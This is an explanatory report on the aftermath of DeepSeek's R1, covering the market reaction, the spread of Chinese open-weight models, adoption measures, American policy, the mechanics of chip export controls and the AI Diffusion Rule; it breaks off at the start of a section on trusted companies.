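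The companies that bought the most chips did not cut back. Within two weeks of the fall, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta had announced or confirmed plans for roughly $320 billion of capital spending in 2025, much of it on data centres and their chips. They then raised their plans. By the end of October, Alphabet's had gone from $75 billion to at least $91 billion, and Meta's from at least $60 billion to at least $70 billion. According to IBTimes Australia, the bank JPMorgan expected about $900 billion of AI spending worldwide in 2026. That figure covers more companies and cannot be compared directly with the earlier plans, but it strongly suggests that spending would keep rising.

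The sellers' prediction was therefore wrong for at least the next 21 months. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

Nadella's prediction did much better, although the spending figures do not prove that the Jevons effect was the cause. Companies were also buying chips to train larger models and keep up with one another, and might have done so if R1 had never appeared. Spending on data centres also reflects expected future use, not just current use. Measuring the elasticity would require data on how much AI use grew as its price fell, excluding growth due to better models. It was still unclear in November 2026 whether the spending would pay off, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply again that month, partly because investors doubted that it would.

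### From a price fall to a national contest

On the evening of 27 January, Trump told Republican members of Congress that DeepSeek should be "a wake-up call for our industries" and that they needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He also saw a benefit, because American companies might now get the same results for less money. Kathleen Brooks, research director at the trading platform XTB, told AFP that the question was whether China could do AI better and more cheaply than the United States, and "if they could win the AI race".

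Nvidia's share price reflected the profits that investors expected from one company, so its fall did not directly measure how the United States was doing against China. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips, and they would have had the same reason to sell if an American laboratory had published DeepSeek's savings. Some American companies stood to gain from cheaper AI. Meta, which bought chips in huge numbers and gave its own models away, was trading higher at midday. DeepSeek had also trained its models on Nvidia's chips.

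The comparison with Sputnik has a similar problem. DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained how it had trained the model, so American developers could use both immediately, whereas the Soviet Union did not give the United States the design of its rocket. R1's test results did show that a Chinese company was closer to the leading American ones than most people had thought, but those results had been public for a week and had not stopped Nvidia's shares from rising.

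Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities known for his optimism about technology shares, called the fall a chance to buy. He told clients on Monday that launching a competitive language model was one thing and building broader AI infrastructure was "a whole other ball game". He expected no major American company to build its AI on DeepSeek.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, treated DeepSeek mainly as a business rival. He called R1 "an impressive model", especially for its price, and said that OpenAI would bring forward some releases. He also said that computing power mattered more than ever, which was the argument for Stargate. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used R1 in an essay that week to argue for stronger export controls on chips.

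## How Chinese open-weight models spread

By November 2026 Airbnb was using a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, in its customer service agent. Airbnb said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which it could do because the models are open-weight. The American start-up Lindy had by then moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek. Dan Ives had expected no major American company to build its AI on DeepSeek.

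### From a free download to a product

A developer first posts the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, usually under a permissive licence. Zhipu, a Beijing company now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the same MIT licence as R1, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. The licence lets other companies sell access to the model without paying Zhipu.

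Few customers have the chips to run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so most rent access from a host. The host loads the weights onto its machines and charges by the token. Several hosts can offer the same model, and competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running it. The customer's data goes to the host and does not have to reach China.

Smaller models also spread through derivatives, the versions that other people make from them. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents, or someone might quantize it, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that three groups that repackage models in such ways accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from Hugging Face.

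Derivatives help the original developer because programmers get used to its models and build tools for them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a feedback loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which bring in more users. Qwen had more than 100,000 derivatives by March 2026.

Low prices were also a major reason these models spread. In February 2026 the Shanghai company MiniMax charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens for its M2.5 model. Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to ITC.ua's *Китайские ИИ-модели захватили 61% глобального рынка* (2026).

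### Why Chinese companies chose openness

R1's success led other Chinese companies towards open releases. Baidu and Moonshot AI, which had kept most of their models closed, moved in that direction between February and July 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*.

Openness let little-known companies reach customers abroad who would not have sent their data to a Chinese service. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing weights and designs won these companies trust. Also, no one can switch off a model that a customer has downloaded. This advantage became more obvious in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, but Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

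A shortage of computing power was another reason for publishing weights. The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026 because demand for its Kimi K3 model was straining its chips. A company in that position can publish its weights and let hosts with more chips serve the customers it cannot. Openness may also help with recruitment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that sharing it makes a company more attractive.

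The main cost of publishing weights is lost revenue, since customers can go to a cheaper host. Some companies limit the loss by selling access before they publish the weights. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July through its own app and an API, which lets other companies' software use the model, and promised the weights by 27 July. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* noted that this turned early interest into customers while Moonshot was planning to go public.

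### The main families after R1

DeepSeek followed R1 with a series of general-purpose models that could also reason. On 1 December 2025 it published the weights of V3.2, which DeepSeek (2025) said performed at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5. It released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and V4.1 Flash, a cheaper and faster model, in September. V4 restored DeepSeek's position on OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. DeepSeek had slipped to seventh place there in March but was first by June, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026).

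By late February, DeepSeek had serious Chinese competition. MiniMax's M2.5 was the most used model on OpenRouter, ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, also built a following with its MiMo models. Moonshot's K3, with more than 2.8 trillion parameters, became the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

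Alibaba released its Qwen models in many sizes, including some small enough to run on a laptop, but for years it kept its largest models, the Max line, closed. In August 2026 it announced that Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would be the first Max model to get open weights, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026).

Alibaba's next model, Qwen4-Max, was closed again. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reported that Alibaba released it on 16 November 2026 only through its API and promised smaller open models without giving a date. Alibaba charged $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, a quarter less than the overseas price of Qwen3.8-Max.

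A month earlier, the Chinese government had proposed its own export controls on advanced AI. The draft would restrict exports of the core technology of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters and models in the world's top ten, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reported that the Ministry of Commerce promised automatic licences for open-source development and said that technology already public would be exempt. But companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately.

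Qwen4-Max is large enough to fall under the draft, so the timing could suggest a connection, but there is no direct evidence of one. Alibaba may simply have gone back to its old practice of charging for its best model and giving away the smaller ones.

### Measuring adoption

No one knows how many people use Chinese open-weight models, because a company that runs one on its own machines doesn't have to report it. Researchers rely mostly on data from Hugging Face and OpenRouter. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. Longpre and colleagues covered 851,000 models of all kinds, including image and speech models. OpenRouter publishes data on its own traffic, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) added up part of it by country.

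| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Language model downloads, November 2023 to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| New derivatives of language models, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 70% | about 26% |
| Downloads of models less than a year old, August 2024 to August 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Requests on OpenRouter, week of 2 November 2026 (OpenRouter) | at least 47% | at least 25% |
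| Tokens on OpenRouter, week to 22 November 2026 (Yicai Global) | at least 53% | at least 9% |

Chinese models lead on every measure, but the margins vary widely. In Longpre and colleagues' count, most downloads were of models from individuals and online groups, which the researchers did not assign to either country. They counted only one download per user per day and excluded models more than a year old, because automated software downloads many of these without anyone using them. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, based on the same project, gave China 44%. The two figures probably differ because they treat repeat downloads and adapted models differently.

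Lambert and Brand counted every request for a model's files as a download, including requests from automatic programs. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads. Without them, the Chinese total would be about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. Small models make up most downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

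Downloads can also understate use. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of employees counts the same as a student who tries it for an afternoon. Hugging Face's counts exclude downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Derivatives are better evidence that someone has worked with a model, but many get little use.

### Chinese dominance on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's figures are a closer measure of actual use because they count the tokens that models read and write. In November 2026, Yicai Global reported that Chinese models had led in weekly tokens for 30 weeks in a row, with 111.16 trillion tokens to American models' 19.21 trillion, almost six times as many. A year earlier, only one Chinese model had been among the top nine.

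The ratio is misleading because the two national totals appear to cover only the nine most-used models. They add up to about 130 trillion tokens, while OpenRouter handled 210 trillion that week. Yicai Global did not sort the models that handled the other 80 trillion by country. The claim of a Chinese lead still holds, since 111 trillion is 53% of all the tokens OpenRouter handled. OpenRouter's own table for a seven-day period ending at about the same time shows a similar total, 112.8 trillion, for the six Chinese models in its top nine.

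The earlier, much-repeated claim that Chinese models had 61% of OpenRouter's tokens in late February 2026 has the same problem. That was their share of the tokens processed by the ten most-used models. The Chinese models in the top ten processed 5.3 trillion of OpenRouter's 12.1 trillion tokens that week, or about 44%.

The Chinese lead is smaller when measured by requests instead of tokens. In the week of 2 November, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Qwen and Tencent together received about 47% of requests, compared with 19.3% for OpenAI and 5.8% for Anthropic. Models that write long answers or work through long tasks use many tokens per request, so they rank higher by tokens.

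Neither figure measures spending. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese models process 60% of the tokens at a tenth of the American price, and American models process the rest. Chinese models would earn $6 for every $40 that American models earn, or about 13% of the total. Yicai Global noted that Chinese companies still struggled to turn traffic into revenue, and that foreign rivals remained strong in more valuable work.

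OpenRouter is also only a small and unusual part of the market. Its data excludes the many customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a large cloud company. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use the data, partly because they thought it was skewed towards models that were hard to get elsewhere. The data is good evidence that programmers who can switch easily between models often choose Chinese ones, but it does not measure China's share of the world market.

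### The lag behind closed American models

Researchers usually measure the gap by how many months Chinese models take to match American ones. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Its tests covered cybersecurity, programming, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, estimated six to nine months.

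In July, CAISI found Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6. Mondaq describes this as a lag of about six months, but Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated the lag at three months and, in 2026, at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

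These estimates differ partly because they use different tests. A developer can tune a model to do well on published tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is on new problems. The lag also varies by subject. K3 topped a coding leaderboard but remained well behind the best American models on cybersecurity tests. How much a lag matters depends on what the model is used for. When models improve quickly, a company six months behind may be unable to do work that its rivals already sell. For a customer with simpler needs, last winter's best model at a tenth of the price may be the better purchase.

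### The American response

The first restrictions were on DeepSeek's app. Texas banned it from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The app sends users' questions to servers in China, so the bans addressed a risk to official data. They did much less to restrict the weights, which an American host can run without sending data to China.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favoured competing with Chinese open models. It argued that open models could become world standards in business and research, so the United States needed leading ones of its own. It proposed giving start-ups and academics easier access to computing power.

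Some officials also wanted restrictions. The Commerce Department drafted rules against Chinese open models in the summer of 2025, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. K3's release a year later strengthened the case within the government for restrictions. Officials considered putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for them. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough legal risk to make heavily regulated companies avoid the models.

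American companies had conflicting interests. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and many technology companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter in July 2026 against regulating them. But the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Both companies were losing business to cheaper Chinese models.

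By November 2026 the US government had still not restricted the models nationally. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the administration was considering a milder measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese AI. Two House committee chairs had also opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. Supporters of these steps feared that American companies would come to depend on Chinese models. A ban could stop American hosts from offering new models, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and companies in other countries could go on using the models.

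American developers have also released open models. OpenAI published the weights of its GPT-OSS models in August 2025, and Nvidia, which profits when more people run AI on its chips, has expanded its Nemotron family. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of similar size. The larger GPT-OSS model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek's V3.2 fell short of its own. American companies can therefore still produce popular open models, but they lack a range of small models like the one that made Qwen so widespread. In November 2026, a free version of Nemotron 3 Ultra was the only American open-weight model among the ten models used most on OpenRouter over the previous 30 days.

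## How the chip controls work and what R1 showed about them

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Some observers concluded the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Others thought the controls worked but came too late to stop DeepSeek. The disagreement depends partly on what the rules measured, which BIS changed in October 2023.

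### The 2022 test of speed and links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell China any chip that reached limits on both its speed and its links to other chips. Officials assumed that AI depended on how powerful each chip was and how many a developer could connect, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The rule also covered chips made in Taiwan, because BIS claims authority over foreign products made with certain American technology or software.

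The measure of speed is now called total processing performance, or TPP. An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) counts each such step as two operations and defines

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

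where MacTOPS is the largest number of these steps the chip can do per second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Datasheets usually count each step as two operations already, so in practice TPP is the speed on the datasheet multiplied by the number of bits. For example, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give 4,800, which was the limit. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

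NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100. That figure assumes that the chip can skip half the work because some of the numbers are zero. BIS counts the speed without this shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion, so

TPP of the H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

This is more than three times the limit. The H100's links to other GPUs carry 900 gigabytes a second, which also exceeded the limit of 600.

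DeepSeek's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that Nvidia slowed those connections to 400 gigabytes a second in the H800. If the H800 kept the H100's separate 128-gigabyte-a-second connection to the rest of the server, its total was 528 gigabytes a second. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. These changes left the H800's TPP the same as the H100's, but the H800 was legal to export because the controls applied only to chips that reached both limits.

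### Performance density and the H20

BIS decided that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 it dropped the limit on links and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. This barred sales of the H800 to China, since BIS refuses most such licences for China.

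BIS also wanted to stop Chinese companies from using weaker chips in larger numbers. Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 would have covered many old chips and gaming chips too, so BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. Newer designs usually have a higher density. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needs a full licence if its density is 5.92 or more. It needs a faster, lighter licence if its density is between 3.2 and 5.92, or if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density is between 1.6 and 5.92.

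Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just inside these limits. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, an unofficial compilation, lists it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which makes its TPP 2,368. EvoKernel Specs' *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists the closely related H200 at 814 square millimetres. If the H20 is the same size, its density is about 2.9.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links to other GPUs (gigabytes a second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
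|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | about 19 | 900 | barred | barred |
| H800 | 15,832 | about 19 | 400 | legal | barred |
| H20 | 2,368 | about 2.9 | 900 | would have been legal | legal |

The H20 has full-speed links because BIS had stopped counting link speed in its export rules. It does arithmetic less than a sixth as fast as the H100, so it is poor for large training runs, but it is good for inference. To generate each new token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. The H20's memory supplies 4.0 terabytes a second, 19% more than the H100's 3.35. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, reported that the H20 ran language models over 20% faster than the H100, which is about the same as the difference in memory speed.

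*The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argues that inference has also become part of training. For example, R1 had to generate many answers for its reinforcement learning, which is inference. The 2023 test focused on arithmetic and still allowed the sale of a chip suited to this part of training. BIS has since begun to consider memory speed as well. According to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*, BIS has since January 2026 reviewed applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second, which would include the H200.

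### Memory and chipmaking machines

Limits on Nvidia's sales would achieve little if China could make equally good chips itself, so BIS also restricts what Chinese chipmakers can buy. In December 2024, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, it added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The limit is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. It applies to memory sold separately, so it did not affect the H20, whose memory comes in the same package as the processor. According to IFP, news of the plan leaked almost six months early, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

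The 2022 rule also covered advanced chipmaking machines, including some that deposit thin metal films on silicon. It required a licence to supply any item under BIS's authority to a Chinese factory known to make advanced chips. But Japan and the Netherlands, which make some of the best machines, had different rules. GuruFocus' *U.S. Eyes New Chip Export Limits After $38 Billion China Sales Surge* reported that a House committee blamed these differences for sales that American companies could not have made. Chinese chipmakers had bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in a year, 66% more than in 2022.

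### The case that the controls backfired

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that controls meant to slow China's progress in AI "may actually be accelerating it". Chinese engineers were finding ways to do more with limited computing power, while American chip companies lost sales. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, added in May that broad restrictions on exports to other countries would leave openings for Chinese competitors.

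DeepSeek's design choices are some evidence for the claim about efficiency. Because the links between H800 chips were slow, its engineers avoided a common training method that splits each layer of a model across several chips, which must then constantly exchange results. They also fitted each server with eight fast network connections to make up for some of the lost speed.

The controls therefore changed how DeepSeek trained its models, but its workarounds mostly made up for a limitation that the H100 does not have. DeepSeek's other efficiency methods, such as its mixture-of-experts design and 8-bit arithmetic, would have cut costs on better chips too, so it had reason to adopt them even without the controls. American developers could use the same methods on more chips.

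Whether the controls failed also depends on what they were for. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up" (CSIS, 2025). R1 was a clear setback by that standard, since it came close to o1 only four months after OpenAI introduced o1. The official purpose was narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described it as restricting China's ability to modernise its military, and R1's scores in mathematics and programming are very little evidence of whether the controls did that.

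### Amodei's defence of the controls

Amodei gave the most detailed defence of the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He competed with DeepSeek and had been calling for stricter controls before R1 appeared.

Amodei thought V3 had cost roughly what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the leading American ones of 2024 should have cost a third to a quarter as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He considered V3 somewhat worse than those models, enough to halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth of theirs. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it spent $40 million, for example, an eighth would be $5 million, close to DeepSeek's $5.6 million. Amodei did not publish the exact cost, and both of his factors are rough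 judgements, so the calculation shows only that V3's cost was plausible on the existing trend.

Like Nadella, Amodei did not expect cheaper AI to reduce demand for chips, because developers would spend the savings on better models. He expected AI that was smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips, and thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get those chips, he thought only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time. If it could, he feared it would put more of its talent and money into military uses and might take the lead. He therefore thought R1 made the controls more important.

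Amodei also denied that DeepSeek's chips proved the controls useless, because he thought the controls were designed to keep millions of chips out of China, not a few tens of thousands. He guessed that the company's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American developers had. Some were H800s, probably shipped before the ban, and some were H20s, which were still legal but which he wanted banned. Any H100s must have been smuggled, he wrote, although Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the controls.

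Dario Amodei was less impressed by R1 than by V3. He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that small amounts of spending brought large gains, and that for a short time several companies could build such a model if they started from a good base model. A commenter on a repost, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objected that he had left out R1-Zero, which the group behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered much more important than R1. But R1-Zero may support his argument about chips. If a model can learn to reason without worked examples from people, computing power becomes a larger part of what a developer needs.

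The argument for the chip controls depends on the race narrative's assumption that a temporary lead can become a lasting one. If that assumption is wrong, keeping millions of chips from China would still slow its companies but would be much less likely to decide the outcome of the race.

### Why the controls acted late

Nvidia sold the H800 in China for nearly seven months before BIS barred it, according to IFP. Nvidia had avoided BIS's earlier limit by giving the chip slower links, so Chinese buyers had those months to stockpile it. When companies asked for more notice of new rules, BIS pointed to the same risk. It said a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking machines and parts for supercomputers.

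The H800s DeepSeek already had kept working after the 2023 ban, so the rule could affect the company only when it needed more computing power. V3's final training run used just 2,048 H800s and took 55 days. If arithmetic had been the only bottleneck, the run would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s, and finishing it in 55 days would have required about 13,700 of them. Training V3 under the 2023 rule would thus have been slower or more expensive, but still possible.

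IFP quotes Liang Wenfeng as saying that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is good evidence that he felt the shortage, but it fits either reading of R1, because a shortage can both hold a company back and make its engineers more careful.

DeepSeek's use of the H800s may also have been less clearly legal than their sale. Since 2022 BIS has restricted the supply of chips for large supercomputers in China, even chips that are otherwise free to export. IFP judged that the machine used for V3 was probably large enough for this rule to apply. If so, better enforcement might have stopped DeepSeek without changing the chip limits.

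### Evidence from 2026

If scarcity mainly makes Chinese developers more efficient, they should keep pace with American ones even as American data centres grow much faster. If the controls take time to work, Chinese models should fall further behind as new models need more computing power, and Chinese companies should have trouble serving all their customers.

The evidence on the controls' effect is mixed so far. Recent estimates put Chinese models about three to nine months behind American ones, with no clear sign that the gap has widened since R1. This counts against the view that the controls would soon leave China far behind. But the gap is a poor measure of how much a chip shortage holds China back, because a developer that distils American models can keep up with less computing power of its own.

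The chip shortage is easier to see in Chinese companies' services. Moonshot, for example, suspended new subscriptions in July 2026. So far, the shortage seems to have limited how many customers Chinese companies can serve more than how good their best models are. The two problems are connected because chips used to serve customers are not available for research or training, which customer revenue helps fund.

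### Huawei's chips and the gap in computing power

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Patel and colleagues placed its Ascend 910B between the A100 and H100 in performance. The compilation that gives the H20's speed lists what appears to be the 910B at 320 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a TPP of 5,120. By that measure, China could already make a chip more than twice as fast as the H20, which Nvidia was allowed to sell there.

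Yet John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote in July 2025 that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could produce. His letter, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, stressed memory and inference. His claim was reasonable on those grounds. IFP cited reports that Huawei's newer 910C achieved about 60% of the H100's performance at inference. If the H20 is 20% faster than the H100, the 910C is about half as fast as the H20. Chinese companies also preferred Nvidia's chips because their programs already used CUDA.

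Huawei's larger problem was making enough chips. Moolenaar estimated that it would make 200,000 910Bs in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors, a ratio of 70 to 1. The Huawei estimate is rough because it assumes the same production as in 2024, and it leaves out chips that Huawei could assemble from parts bought abroad. The ratio also counts fast and slow processors equally.

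Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million dies from TSMC. Dies are the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. IFP thought Huawei's stockpiles might be enough for around a million 910Cs. If Huawei had assembled all of them in 2025, the ratio would have fallen to about 12 to 1, and Huawei would then have had to rely on Chinese factories for more.

China also had about a million H20s by the spring of 2025, and its companies had ordered 1.3 million more. In raw processing power, a million H20s equal only about 150,000 H100s, but for inference they may equal more than a million H100s. No single figure for China's share of the world's computing power can therefore describe its ability both to train models and to run them.

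Huawei can help most easily with running AI models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes running DeepSeek's models on a Huawei system that connects 384 Ascend chips. For comparison, DeepSeek's own service processed users' prompts on groups of 32 Nvidia H800s and generated answers on groups of 144. A large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so faults and immature software do more damage. Even if Chinese developers train only on Nvidia's chips, they can use Huawei's to serve customers and keep more of the Nvidia chips for training.

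American sceptics of the controls worry that each lost Nvidia sale gives Huawei a customer and a reason to improve. IFP, which supports the controls, replied that Huawei could not meet the demand anyway, and that Nvidia could sell every chip its suppliers made, so the capacity used for H20s could produce better chips for American buyers. Moolenaar proposed a compromise in which the limits would stay just above the best chip China could make in quantity, rising as China improved. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this would work less well for military purposes, since an army might use faster chips that China could make only in small numbers.

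### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Public data do not show how many of DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips, if any, were smuggled H100s. Amodei argued that smuggling could not undo the controls regardless. He wrote that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would find it hard to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be difficult to move physically.

The TSMC dies are a partial counterexample. TSMC, a legitimate manufacturer, made them for customers that concealed Huawei's involvement, so Huawei did not need to smuggle finished chips past customs in large numbers. In January 2025 BIS responded by requiring factories to presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless an approved designer vouches for its speed or a trusted company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. IFP also proposed that Nvidia's chips verify roughly which country they are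 in by measuring how long signals take to reach them.

Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter China. The 2023 rule requires a licence when a company headquartered in China buys controlled chips for a subsidiary abroad. But as CSET noted at the time, it did not stop such companies from renting the same chips from cloud providers, including American ones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* also lists third-party computing among the things that remained available to China.

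Chinese developers can rent chips abroad, so counts of the chips inside China understate what they can use. Renting also complicates the dispute over R1. If a Chinese company keeps up by training on Nvidia chips rented abroad, its success shows a gap in the controls, but not that it can do without the chips.

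## The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

On 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency and five days before DeepSeek released R1, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions broad enough to let most sales through. The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May, two days before the deadline for exporters to comply.

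### Why BIS looked beyond China

BIS's earlier controls covered China and several dozen other countries. Most buyers in the remaining countries needed no licence, so BIS often had no record of who held the chips. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in those countries to buy chips they could not get at home.

BIS was also worried about where the largest data centres would be. Leading developers planned to build clusters many times larger than any that existed, and these did not have to be in the United States. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper, Harithas (2025) expected them to go wherever power was cheap, building was easy and governments offered generous incentives. Some of those governments might not reliably side with Washington or be able to keep Beijing out.

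But BIS wanted some of this computing to be abroad, because it thought American developers might need large clusters there to stay ahead, and that foreign companies would find uses for AI that American ones missed. It therefore tried to control the largest clusters without restricting ordinary purchases.

### Three groups of countries

The first group consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models.

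The most restricted group consisted of 25 countries under American arms embargoes, according to the law firm Steptoe, with China the most important. BIS would continue to refuse most license applications for these countries.

All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, were in the middle group. They included India, Poland, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each country got a total quota of 790 million TPP, the measure of chip speed in the American controls, for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its quota and refuse them after that. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count towards the quota.

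An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota was worth

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

This matches the figure of 50,000 advanced GPUs in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A country that bought Blackwell chips, which have more than twice the H100's TPP, would have reached its limit with fewer than 25,000. A government could double its limit by promising Washington that it would protect the chips and align its export controls with US controls.

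Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders were smaller than this, especially those from universities and hospitals. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, so a buyer could have accumulated a larger cluster in two years. BIS limited the exception to direct sales and required buyers to certify that they had not exceeded the limit, though a smuggler with several front companies might have evaded both conditions.

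### Larger allowances for trusted companies

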